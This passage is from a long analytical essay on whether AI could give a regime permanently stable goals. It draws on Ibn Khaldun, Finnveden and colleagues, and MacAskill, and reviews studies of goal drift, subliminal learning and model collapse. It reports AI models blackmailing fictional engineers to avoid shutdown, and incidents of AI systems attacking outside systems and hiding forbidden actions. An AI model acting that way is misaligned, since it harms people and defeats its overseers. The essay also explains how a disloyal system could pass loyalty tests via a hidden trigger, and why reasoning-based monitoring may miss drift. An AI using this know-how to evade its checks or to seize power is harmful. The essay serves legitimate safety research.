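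Success can end a regime's effort only if its goal can be completed. A regime built to win a war might stop striving once it had won, as Ibn Khaldun's conquerors did. Most of the goals Finnveden and colleagues give as examples have no such end point. A regime that had to enforce a ban on certain weapons, or make sure that people revered a particular religion, would still have as much to do after a thousand years.

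| Cause of decay | What it needs | Would an AI regime have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Heirs who learn of the founding at second hand | Only if successor models replace the founding systems |
| Softening | Characters that comfort can reshape | No childhood, but continued learning might do the same |
| Exclusion of the group | Members who want power for themselves | Depends on whether copies care which of them rules |
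| End of effort | An aim that can be completed | Depends on the aim |
| Rising pay | Followers who expect more than their parents had | Probably not, unless they want resources for themselves |

### How much does death matter?

In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was the great weakness of totalitarian states. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Their successors changed course. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and let the party treat Stalin as a tyrant. Deng Xiaoping, who won the struggle that followed Mao's death in 1976, in practice returned farming to private hands. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev.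 Six years later the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan thinks the old policies could have continued, but the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them.

This looks like the fading of founding motivation, which Stalin seems to have feared. *As the Generations Churn*, an essay on generational change in communist Russia and China, quotes the historian Zubok as saying Stalin worried that the next generation of officials could not provide ideological leadership. But Caplan's explanation differs from Ibn Khaldun's. Caplan thinks senior officials lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

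Caplan adds a second cause in a blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. He says that revolutions favour bloodthirsty true believers who take risks, whereas an established regime attracts cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. The timing is close to Ibn Khaldun's, but the change comes from a different kind of person seeking office, so nobody has to grow soft or forget anything. One of Caplan's readers suggested that a dictator also gets rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as himself, leaving only milder men to succeed him.

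In *What the Future Holds*, a short summary of his chapter, Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". AI could help solve it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI system would not age, and that no accident or assassin could remove it if the regime kept copies in many places.

They also report an estimate that makes ageing look less important. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. In an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018), he explained that he had used databases of political leaders to model how a ruler's age changes his chance of losing power. Dictators lasted about twelve years on average, and relatively few died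 at home in bed. Most were removed by the powerful people around them. Their risk of losing power was highest at the start, dropped as they got rid of competitors, and later rose slowly, partly because of age.

According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 per cent. That implies an annual risk of losing power of about 0.34 per cent over the 65 years from 1953 to 2018. Sandberg's figures imply that an unageing dictator would last only about sixteen years on average. If the risk is constant, that is about 6 per cent a year, and the chance of lasting another 65 years is under 2 per cent. Stalin had already killed many of his rivals, so his risk was surely below average, but Caplan's estimate requires it to have been about eighteen times lower.

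Both men could still be right, because Sandberg measured how long rulers last, while Caplan was explaining why regimes change their aims. *When Dictators Die*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that a dictator's death in office usually leaves the autocratic system in place. In Moscow and Beijing, too, the party kept power after Stalin and Mao but used it differently. An AI regime that never had to replace its leaders would avoid this kind of change.

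But Sandberg's result also means that an immortal ruler would still face the larger danger, because the ruler's generals could be disloyal. Finnveden and colleagues answer that AI systems sharing the regime's goal could do every job the regime depends on, from commanding the army to producing energy. Then no one whose help the regime needed would have a motive for a coup. Their argument depends much more on this loyalty than on immortality.

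### Copying without loss

In Ibn Khaldun's account, each handover from father to son loses something, and nobody can go back to the original to restore what was lost. If each generation keeps 80 per cent of a trait from the one before, 51 per cent is left after three handovers and 11 per cent after ten.

Computers can avoid this loss by comparing copies. Suppose a regime stores its goal in three places, and each copy independently has a 0.01 probability of being wrong in any year. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, and the probability of that is (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. With five copies, it is about 0.00001.

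The regime also has to repair the damage. Without repairs, each copy would have a 63 per cent chance of being wrong after a century, and there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least two of the three were wrong. If the regime compared the three copies every year and overwrote any copy that differed from the other two, the chance of losing the goal during the century would be only about 3 per cent. Five copies would cut it to 0.1 per cent. A dynasty cannot make this kind of repair, because by the time the great-grandson goes wrong there is no undamaged builder left to copy.

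Engineers have more efficient methods than storing everything several times. Finnveden and colleagues cite a theorem of information theory that, for long enough messages, the risk of error can be made as small as desired while the extra storage stays a fixed proportion of the total. The regime could also protect its calculations by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The hardware needed would grow only slightly faster than the number of steps. Because an earthquake or fire could destroy all the machines at one site, the regime would keep copies at many sites and replace any that it lost.

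The regime could store something much richer than a written constitution. Writing preserves very little of what its authors thought, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind, such as an AI system that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the regime's founders, or a detailed computer emulation of a founder's brain. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

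They call the possible result lock-in, meaning that some important feature of society becomes very unlikely ever to change, and they are thinking of millions of years. *Here Are The Pathways*, a recent post by the founder of Formation Research, uses the term for anything that stays stable for centuries or longer. The Ottoman family's hold on its throne would count by that standard, so this looser kind of lock-in is possible without AI.

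### Learning can change a goal

Error correction protects a goal from damage, but a system could also change its own goal while working as designed. To govern, it has to learn new facts and new ways of doing things. If its goal sits in a separate part of the program, such as a formula that scores outcomes, learning can leave the goal unchanged. Human values seem instead to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which experience can alter.

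In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural life span, yet their values often change greatly, and people's values change within a single lifetime. This is a good objection to any argument that rests on immortality alone, though firms and nations are weak evidence about machines because new people keep joining them. Hanson also doubts that AI systems will have values in a separate module.

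Finnveden and colleagues accept that learning might cause goal drift, a gradual change in what a system pursues. They describe how a regime could catch systems that drifted, rather than trying to prove that none would. It could regularly reset systems to an earlier state that it had thoroughly tested. Systems whose jobs required long experience couldn't do them if they were reset, so they would instead work under supervisors that had learned less and therefore had less opportunity to drift. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block a disastrous one.

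For the most important decisions, the regime could start up the original system, which had experienced nothing since the founding, and ask what it would do. This step is central to the version of the argument in MacAskill's 2025 Forethought essay, where a dominant power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, stores copies of the AGI in several places, and reloads the original to check that the working versions still follow their initial goals. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they had meant.

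The last safeguard is a vote, in which many copies with slightly different experience would judge the same question and the regime would follow the majority. This removes random drift, as Finnveden and colleagues say, but identical systems are likely to share their weaknesses. An argument that persuades one copy to abandon its goal, for example, may well persuade the rest. Suppose each of three copies still has a 1 per cent chance of error, and a tenth of this risk comes from causes that affect all of them together. The majority then errs with a probability of about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure, and adding thousands of copies could not bring it below 0.001.

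A regime could reduce this danger by giving the copies the same evidence in different orders and treating any disagreement among them as a warning. This would expose an argument that persuades only when it comes first, but not one that persuades every copy regardless of order. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if careful moral thinking leads all minds to similar conclusions, their claim would hold only for regimes that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions.

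### Who briefs the founder?

A restored copy of the original AI would not know what had happened since the founding. Somebody would have to tell it, and whoever wrote the summary could influence its verdict. After missing three centuries, it might depend on its advisers almost as much as North Africa's infant sultans depended on the viziers who governed in their names.

Finnveden and colleagues propose bringing back many copies of the original and giving each a different summary. The copies could comment on which summaries were fair, then discuss the case among themselves. They admit this might not remove all the arbitrariness. It should still make deception much harder than it was for a vizier, because no single adviser would control everything the ruler heard.

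Applying old goals to new conditions raises a deeper problem. Suppose the founders told the regime to preserve democracy, and AI systems later outnumber people a thousand to one. The stored goal may not settle whether those systems should vote. Two later versions might reach opposite conclusions, and each could sincerely claim to be faithful to the founders. The regime then needs some way to tell drift from a reasonable response to new facts.

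Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs of drift. A system may have a goal that plainly contradicts the founders' stated values. An earlier version of the system, given a fair summary, may be sure that the current one has broken a rule the founders never wanted broken. Or the current system's verdict may depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it received the arguments. In the democracy example, the first sign would be absent, and the second would depend on what the earlier version thought democracy was for. The second test also favours caution, since an earlier version may reject a good conclusion that it has not learned enough to understand.

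They would also let one central authority interpret the goal. Other systems would only need to want to do what that authority decided, even if they didn't share the founders' values in every detail. This would stop distant parts of the regime from developing conflicting interpretations and fighting over them. But it would make the authority a single point of failure, so they suggest several interpreters who settle their differences before anyone acts.

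If all this still gave no clear answer, the regime could choose a safe second-best option. It could even train weak AIs to recognise the troublesome information and keep it away from other AI systems. A very cautious regime might ban philosophy, and then stop all technological and social change, so that no situation could arise that its founders had not considered.

### A goal that nobody follows

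The Soviet Union kept the writings of Marx and Lenin intact, but in Caplan's account, senior officials stopped believing in the system while its doctrine remained official. Accurate storage would not have helped, because the people who were supposed to act on those writings had changed. Ibn Khaldun's third generation likewise keeps the dynasty's emblems after losing the qualities they stood for.

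An AI regime could fail in the same way. It might hold perfect copies of its goal at a hundred sites while the systems that ran the army pursued something else. A restored original would have only as much power as those systems gave it. Similarly, the later Abbasid caliphs were still treated as the source of authority while their soldiers governed.

Finnveden and colleagues would deal with this by testing loyalty. The regime could place a copy of a system in a simulated crisis and watch what it did. The testers would be at least as capable as the system, so they should know which clues might reveal that the crisis was not real. They could question thousands of copies under different conditions. They could also examine a system's internal computations for signs of disloyalty, including attempts to work out whether it was being tested.

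However, behavioural tests cannot cover situations that testers are unable to create. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product can be practically impossible. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the prime factors of a particular huge number, which it could check instantly. Testers could not fake that signal without finding the factors themselves. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the regime could supervise a system whenever it received a kind of input that nobody could have tested, or could look inside the system for a disloyal plan.

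Looking inside an AI system requires tools for understanding how it reaches its decisions. Finnveden and colleagues are significantly uncertain about how good these tools will become, but they think it more likely than not that a regime could eventually build AGI it understood well, if it chose designs for that purpose and accepted the tradeoffs. Experiments on existing models can show whether their behaviour changes when a situation looks like a test, but not what a regime could achieve after centuries of work.

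MacAskill describes a more direct way to secure loyalty. Rulers who could choose the preferences of every new being would have subjects who endorsed the regime from the start and needed little watching. Minds that could edit themselves might also choose to hold some belief with unshakeable certainty. If this worked, it would solve Ibn Khaldun's problem with heirs. But a ruler would need to know that the design had succeeded, which brings back the problem of testing, and a mind that no evidence could move could not correct a mistake in its fixed belief.

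### Fixing the goals in the first place

These safeguards all require that someone can give AI systems a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had solved this problem, known as alignment, but argued that people who wanted lock-in would need to solve only an easier version. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant regime could ban competing systems, so it could use slow, expensive alignment methods. Its founders might also accept AI systems whose values only roughly matched their own, since the alternative would be to trust many generations of human heirs.

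The argument applies less directly to misaligned AI systems that have seized power. Finnveden and colleagues say that such systems would probably end up in control if alignment isn't solved, but they leave aside whether their rule would be stable. Some of their argument carries over, because error correction and resets work for any goal. A misaligned system might also be willing to preserve itself exactly as it was, and it could copy itself without understanding how its goals worked.

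Other parts carry over less well. Training would have given these systems goals that nobody selected, so the goals might be vague or inconsistent, and systems from different developers might have different goals. They would then resemble a tribe of many families, each with its own claim to lead. If the regime wanted a more capable successor model, it would also have to give that model the goals it intended, which its human developers had failed to do. It might do better than they did, especially if it had no competitors and could take its time. Until it succeeded, every new model would carry some risk of ruining the regime.

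A regime could build lasting stability in stages. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", where each period of security gives rulers time to prepare a longer one. In his Forethought essay, a government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Finnveden and colleagues had earlier made a similar point about improving stability gradually.

Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose a regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, and the periods start at ten years and double in length each time. Ten periods would cover 10,230 years, but the chance of surviving all ten would be only 35 per cent, and it would keep falling towards zero with each further period. If the risk of failure instead halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and so on, the chance of surviving for ever would be about 81 per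 cent. The regime therefore has to make each longer period safer than the shorter one before it. MacAskill gives reasons to expect that better technology would help, but he does not show that the risk would fall this quickly.

### Can a regime survive without changing?

Lemire (2015) distinguishes two ways software can decay in a blog post on Hanson's ideas. A program that nobody maintains stops working properly because the systems around it change. Hanson thinks that a program that people keep updating also gets worse, because every change makes it more fragile and harder to change again. Lemire calls this "Hanson's law of computing" and asks whether an artificial intelligence would grow old. If both kinds of decay applied to an AI regime, it would decay whether or not it kept adapting.

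In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson says he sees the same tendency in brains, product designs, species and individual cells. Lemire's counterexample is the open-source software that runs much of the internet, such as the Apache web server, which has stayed useful through years of revision. The example shows that decay can be slow when capable people keep working on a system. But it covers a few decades at most, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI regime could keep decay that slow for thousands of years.

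Hanson applies the idea to minds in *More Than Death, Fear Decay*. He thinks people who imagine an AI preserving its values forever underestimate this kind of decay. He has also written about "ems", human minds scanned and run as software, and guesses that an em would become fragile after a few centuries of experience. Its owners would then have to replace it with a copy of a fresh scan.

Replacing a worn-out mind with a fresh copy is much like resetting an AI system, so Hanson's own remedy supports part of the lock-in argument. But a fresh copy is suited to the world as it was when the copy was made. The more the world has changed since then, the more the copy has to learn before it is useful, and learning is what made the old mind fragile. Resets therefore work best when the world changes little.

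A regime powerful enough to stop change could arrange this for itself. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely. But a regime that halted technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, though that is about a billion years away.

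Rivals would endanger the regime much earlier. Caplan argued that a totalitarian state that cuts itself off from the world protects its future leaders from foreign ideas for a few generations, but also falls behind until its neighbours can overwhelm it. He thought a totalitarian world government would avoid this problem because it would have no neighbours to fall behind. MacAskill adds two conditions that would help a regime stay unchanged. One is that people or AI systems have already made every major invention, so no new technology can upset the balance of power. The other is that defending territory has become so much easier than conquering it that even a weak state is safe.

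An AI regime without challengers, like the sultans of Egypt in Ibn Khaldun's account, could safely be rigid and might keep its goals for a very long time. A regime with capable rivals would have to keep learning and building better systems, so its goals would be only as secure as its methods for aligning those systems and detecting drift. Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about this part of the argument. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they say they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

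## Do today's AI systems keep their goals over time and across generations?

Language models from late 2025 keep an assigned goal through a long task much better than those of 2024 did. But many of them abandon the goal when they take over work from an agent that has already strayed from it. New models also pick up traits from the older models that help train them, including traits that developers tried to filter out. In the experiments so far, such changes come from what a system has just read, the pressures of training, or copying another system's output, rather than from comfort.

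How well an AI system's goals persist depends greatly on whether developers copy the model or train a new one. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Copying the weights reproduces the model exactly, but training a successor does not, because developers adjust a different set of weights, often using answers that earlier models wrote. The theoretical case that AI systems could keep their goals for millions of years relies mainly on copying, whereas AI companies keep replacing their models with newly trained ones.

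### Keeping a goal through a long task

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so drift during a task has to come from its context, meaning the instructions, messages and record of past actions it reads before each step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having four models manage portfolios at a simulated investment firm. Each agent had a system prompt, the standing instructions it read first, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. Over thirty simulated quarters, the agents received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news stories about more successful rivals, which put pressure on them to pursue the other goal without any instruction to switch.

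The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks that suited its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it put there under pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the score was 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it stated the goal of cutting emissions. A firmer prompt, which told agents that the stated goal was their only one and that they should ignore the other, removed most of the drift.

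The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, strayed furthest from the plainly stated profit goal, with drift scores above 0.9. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages were best at drawing models away from the goal when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Some of this drift may therefore have been a return to values learned in training, after a short instruction had set a different goal.

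In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits first and then switch to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought after the switch, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Agents tended to drift more by failing to sell the wrong stocks they already held than by buying more of them.

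The length of the record doesn't seem to have been the main cause. When the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' own replies with random strings, drift increased as the strings accumulated. Agents apparently imitate whatever pattern of behaviour they find in their record. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

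### Inheriting another agent's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With an explicit prompt, all the newer models kept to the profit goal through thirty quarters of pressure, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. When the record was longer and included a change of goals, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. The others invested new money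 correctly but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget.

An agent's own record can have the same effect. In another test, each agent spent fifteen quarters maximising profits, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profits. The reasoning version of Claude switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Following past behaviour instead of current instructions looks a little like the force of habit in Ibn Khaldun's theory, except that an operator can delete the agent's record and start again with the same weights.

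Deleting the record is the simplest version of the reset that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman proposed, and it should completely remove drift that comes from context. But the record also contains everything the agent has learned about its task. If the operator gives the record to a fresh copy to preserve that experience, the copy gets the bad example too.

How much drift agents inherited depended on the setting. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. They were prompted to put insured patients first but received messages urging them to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading stocks. A move towards treating the sickest patients first is also an odd thing to count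 as a failure, though it does show an agent departing from its instructions.

Both trading studies measured how well models kept to a goal given in a prompt. A misaligned AI system that had taken power would presumably be acting on goals from its training, and these experiments provide little evidence about how stable such goals are. They do suggest that more capable models resist pressure better if their instructions are clear. But when a model inherited a bad record, neither clear instructions nor a general tendency to obey the system prompt was enough to prevent drift. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it, yet it was among the models that drifted most after inheriting such a record.

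### Traits that survive filtering

Developers often train a new model, the student, to imitate answers written by an older model, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that appears unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train the student, a copy of the same model that never saw the instruction about cats, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats much more often than before the training.

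According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction to love an animal acts like a constant push on the teacher's internal activity, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. The student learns to imitate those numbers by developing a similar push, which also changes which animal it prefers. This would explain why the effect is strongest between copies of the same model, since the same push is more likely to have the same effect in both.

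Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it only when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the system prompt. One student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, up from 9 per cent before training. Without the prompt used in its training, it mentioned them in 13 per cent.

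Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced the effect while adjusting all of a model's weights (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026), so the effect does not depend on LoRA. They also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. The table gives the share of runs in which the student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group, and the typical gain in those runs.

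| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

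Most of these models had only 160 million weights, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the models people use today. But the pattern suggests that a company is much more likely to pass on hidden traits if its new model starts from the same weights as the old one. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. It describes a training constraint that suppressed the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

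Some of the traits passed on in these studies are more serious than a liking for wolves. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher agent had an unsafe habit but carried out only safe tasks that did not call for it. A student trained on records of those tasks still acquired the habit, even after the researchers removed every record containing suspicious keywords. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the student writes all of the training text and the teacher only scores each word. Inspecting the text for bad content would not help much in that case, because the teacher wrote none of it.

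Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. The traits were confusion about the date, blackmail in a contrived test, and a tendency to express negative emotion. Engels and Nanda traced the first two largely to the teacher model that had written the examples. Both disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers to certain small sets of questions, but not when those questions were dropped from the training data. Presumably the original teacher's remaining answers were enough to pass the traits on.

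Engels and Nanda could not say which features of the data carried the traits, and they list subliminal learning as one of seven possible explanations. Rosser and Lee had similar trouble removing habits from an open model called OLMo, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering out examples that showed a habit often made very little difference.

Ibn Khaldun worried that heirs would lose the founders' good qualities, whereas these developers are struggling to stop new models from inheriting bad ones. The same process could preserve good behaviour. Engels and Nanda point out that once a teacher model behaves well, passing on that behaviour to later models should be easier than filtering out bad behaviour. But a lineage of models could keep an unwanted goal for the same reason, without its developers ever seeing it in the training data.

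### Models that learn from models

Models lose knowledge more easily than they lose these traits. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model in a series trains on the previous model's output, the later models gradually lose information about the original data, an effect known as model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises this result and the remedies researchers have proposed since.

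In the simplest case, each generation draws ten numbers from the previous generation's bell curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. On average, the new curve's variance, a measure of its spread, is nine-tenths of the old one's. After ten generations, about 35 per cent of the original variance is left. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a theoretical result in which the curve shrinks to a single point if this goes on for long enough. This can happen without an error in any generation, because each has too few examples to capture the full range of the previous curve and cannot go back to the original.

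Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models did not collapse when the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. Earlier studies had mostly replaced the old data with each generation's output, and replacement did lead towards collapse. If every generation adds as much text as there was at the start, real data makes up only a tenth of the total after nine generations, but that can still be enough to keep later models from collapsing.

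Later studies found that a model trained on such a growing pile of output can still do worse than one trained only on real data. One theoretical analysis found that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since successive models can get somewhat worse without becoming useless. Most of these experiments also leave out the fact that developers choose which output to train on.

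How fast a series of models degrades depends on the model. *Break Step* (2026) trained eight small models on their own output for several generations. In five of them, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 33 to 100 per cent within three generations. The other three became incoherent in the same period, and two of these began to produce lists of words and switch between languages. A standard check for repetitive text missed this failure and rated the two models' output as diverse, because every piece of gibberish was different.

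*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) studied eight small models that learned from a shared pool of text over five generations. It found that having one model supply most of the pool slowed drift more than it changed its direction.

A successor can also start from its predecessor's weights instead of learning everything again from text. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated world of facts. While the facts stayed the same, models that inherited weights built up knowledge from one generation to the next. With 30 per cent fresh data, they scored 0.65, compared with 0.55 for models that restarted each generation with entirely fresh data. When the facts changed, models with inherited weights gave two to four times as many outdated answers as models that restarted with the same share of fresh data. As the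 rate of change increased, their accuracy also fell four times as quickly.

Inheriting weights still gave better results at the fastest rate of change that the researchers report for this comparison, but the advantage had shrunk from 0.46 to 0.17. This fits the theoretical argument that an AI regime could preserve itself most easily in a world that changed little. But these experiments measure knowledge and fluency, so they do not show whether a goal would fade at the same rate, or at all.

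### Do groups of agents stay cooperative?

Vallinder and Hughes, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), studied whether a group of agents would become more or less cooperative over generations. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the researchers paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount given.

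A group in which everyone gives gets rich, but a miser in a generous group gets richer still. At the end of each generation, the richer half of the agents survived, and newcomers received advice based on the survivors' strategies. This should favour misers unless the other agents refuse to give to them, which they could do because they saw information about how a recipient had behaved in earlier rounds.

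Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents finished with much higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs of the same model. So cooperation does not have to decay when one generation of agents replaces another, even under rules that reward selfishness. The models' weights never changed during the experiment, so any change in behaviour came from which strategies survived and which ones newcomers copied.

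These agents were also told to maximise their own holdings, so the experiment provides little evidence about copies of an AI that all aim for the same outcome.

Other agents rewrite their own memories, tools or weights as they gain experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines how such agents can become less safe without anybody intending it, which it calls misevolution. It offers several hypotheses about the cause. Developers often add safety training late, so it may be shallow and easy to wear away. Agents may trust their own past experience too much. And if an agent keeps refining whatever helps it complete tasks, it may gradually start to ignore safety rules that get in the way. If this last hypothesis is right, repeated success causes the drift by determining which habits the agent keeps, not by making the agent lazy. The agent may even pursue its task harder than before.

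Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Anthropic found in 2025 that its own and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in a scenario where it could act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction, about how AIs behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had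 a name other than Claude.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI always declined to do anything wrong. Then they tried versions in which the AI also explained the ethical reasons for its choice. Finally, they used conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

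| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Examples with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice produced the most impressive result, because the advice looked so unlike the tests. It also did best on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test had mostly taught the model to behave well in that kind of scenario.

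It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice, Claude wrote an answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, nearly as often as with no extra training. But rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once. It also meant that Claude, as the teacher, consulted the founders' own text for every answer instead of relying on earlier models' interpretations of it.

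Ibn Khaldun ranked the builder, who learned by doing, above the son, who learned from him in person, and the grandson, who could only imitate. A model trained only on examples is a little like the grandson, and one that also learns the reasons behind them is more like the son. The analogy is loose, since both kinds of model learn by imitating text and neither has a builder's experience.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training also aimed to make the model harmless, so we would expect it to reinforce those benefits. A harder test would be to train the model for something else, such as solving difficult problems, and see whether its good values survive.

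OpenAI's researchers tried something closer to that in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, with discouraging results. They added documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through a model's training. The bad documents made the model less aligned in situations similar to the ones they described, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, it made little difference which documents the model had read. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it's hard to tell which difference explains their conflicting results. At the least, OpenAI's result shows that later training can erase the effects of earlier training on a model's values.

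Anthropic's own researchers have since become more cautious. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most simple methods worked only close to the situations they trained on, but Lindsey's update suggests that teaching reasons has not solved the problem. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked outside computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

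He adds that drift may be getting harder to notice. Researchers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they act. But Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor may therefore find that both write the same respectable reasons, and would have to examine their internal activity to learn whether they act on the same goals.

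## Would human rulers served by AI still need cohesion, and would they lose it?

If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, human rulers could hold power without a cohesive group behind them, provided the systems were really loyal. In several experiments, people did worse or gave up sooner after losing an AI assistant, although other studies found no lasting harm. How much a weak heir would matter depends on whom the AI systems obey and whether anyone would notice if they stopped obeying.

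### The minister behind the curtain

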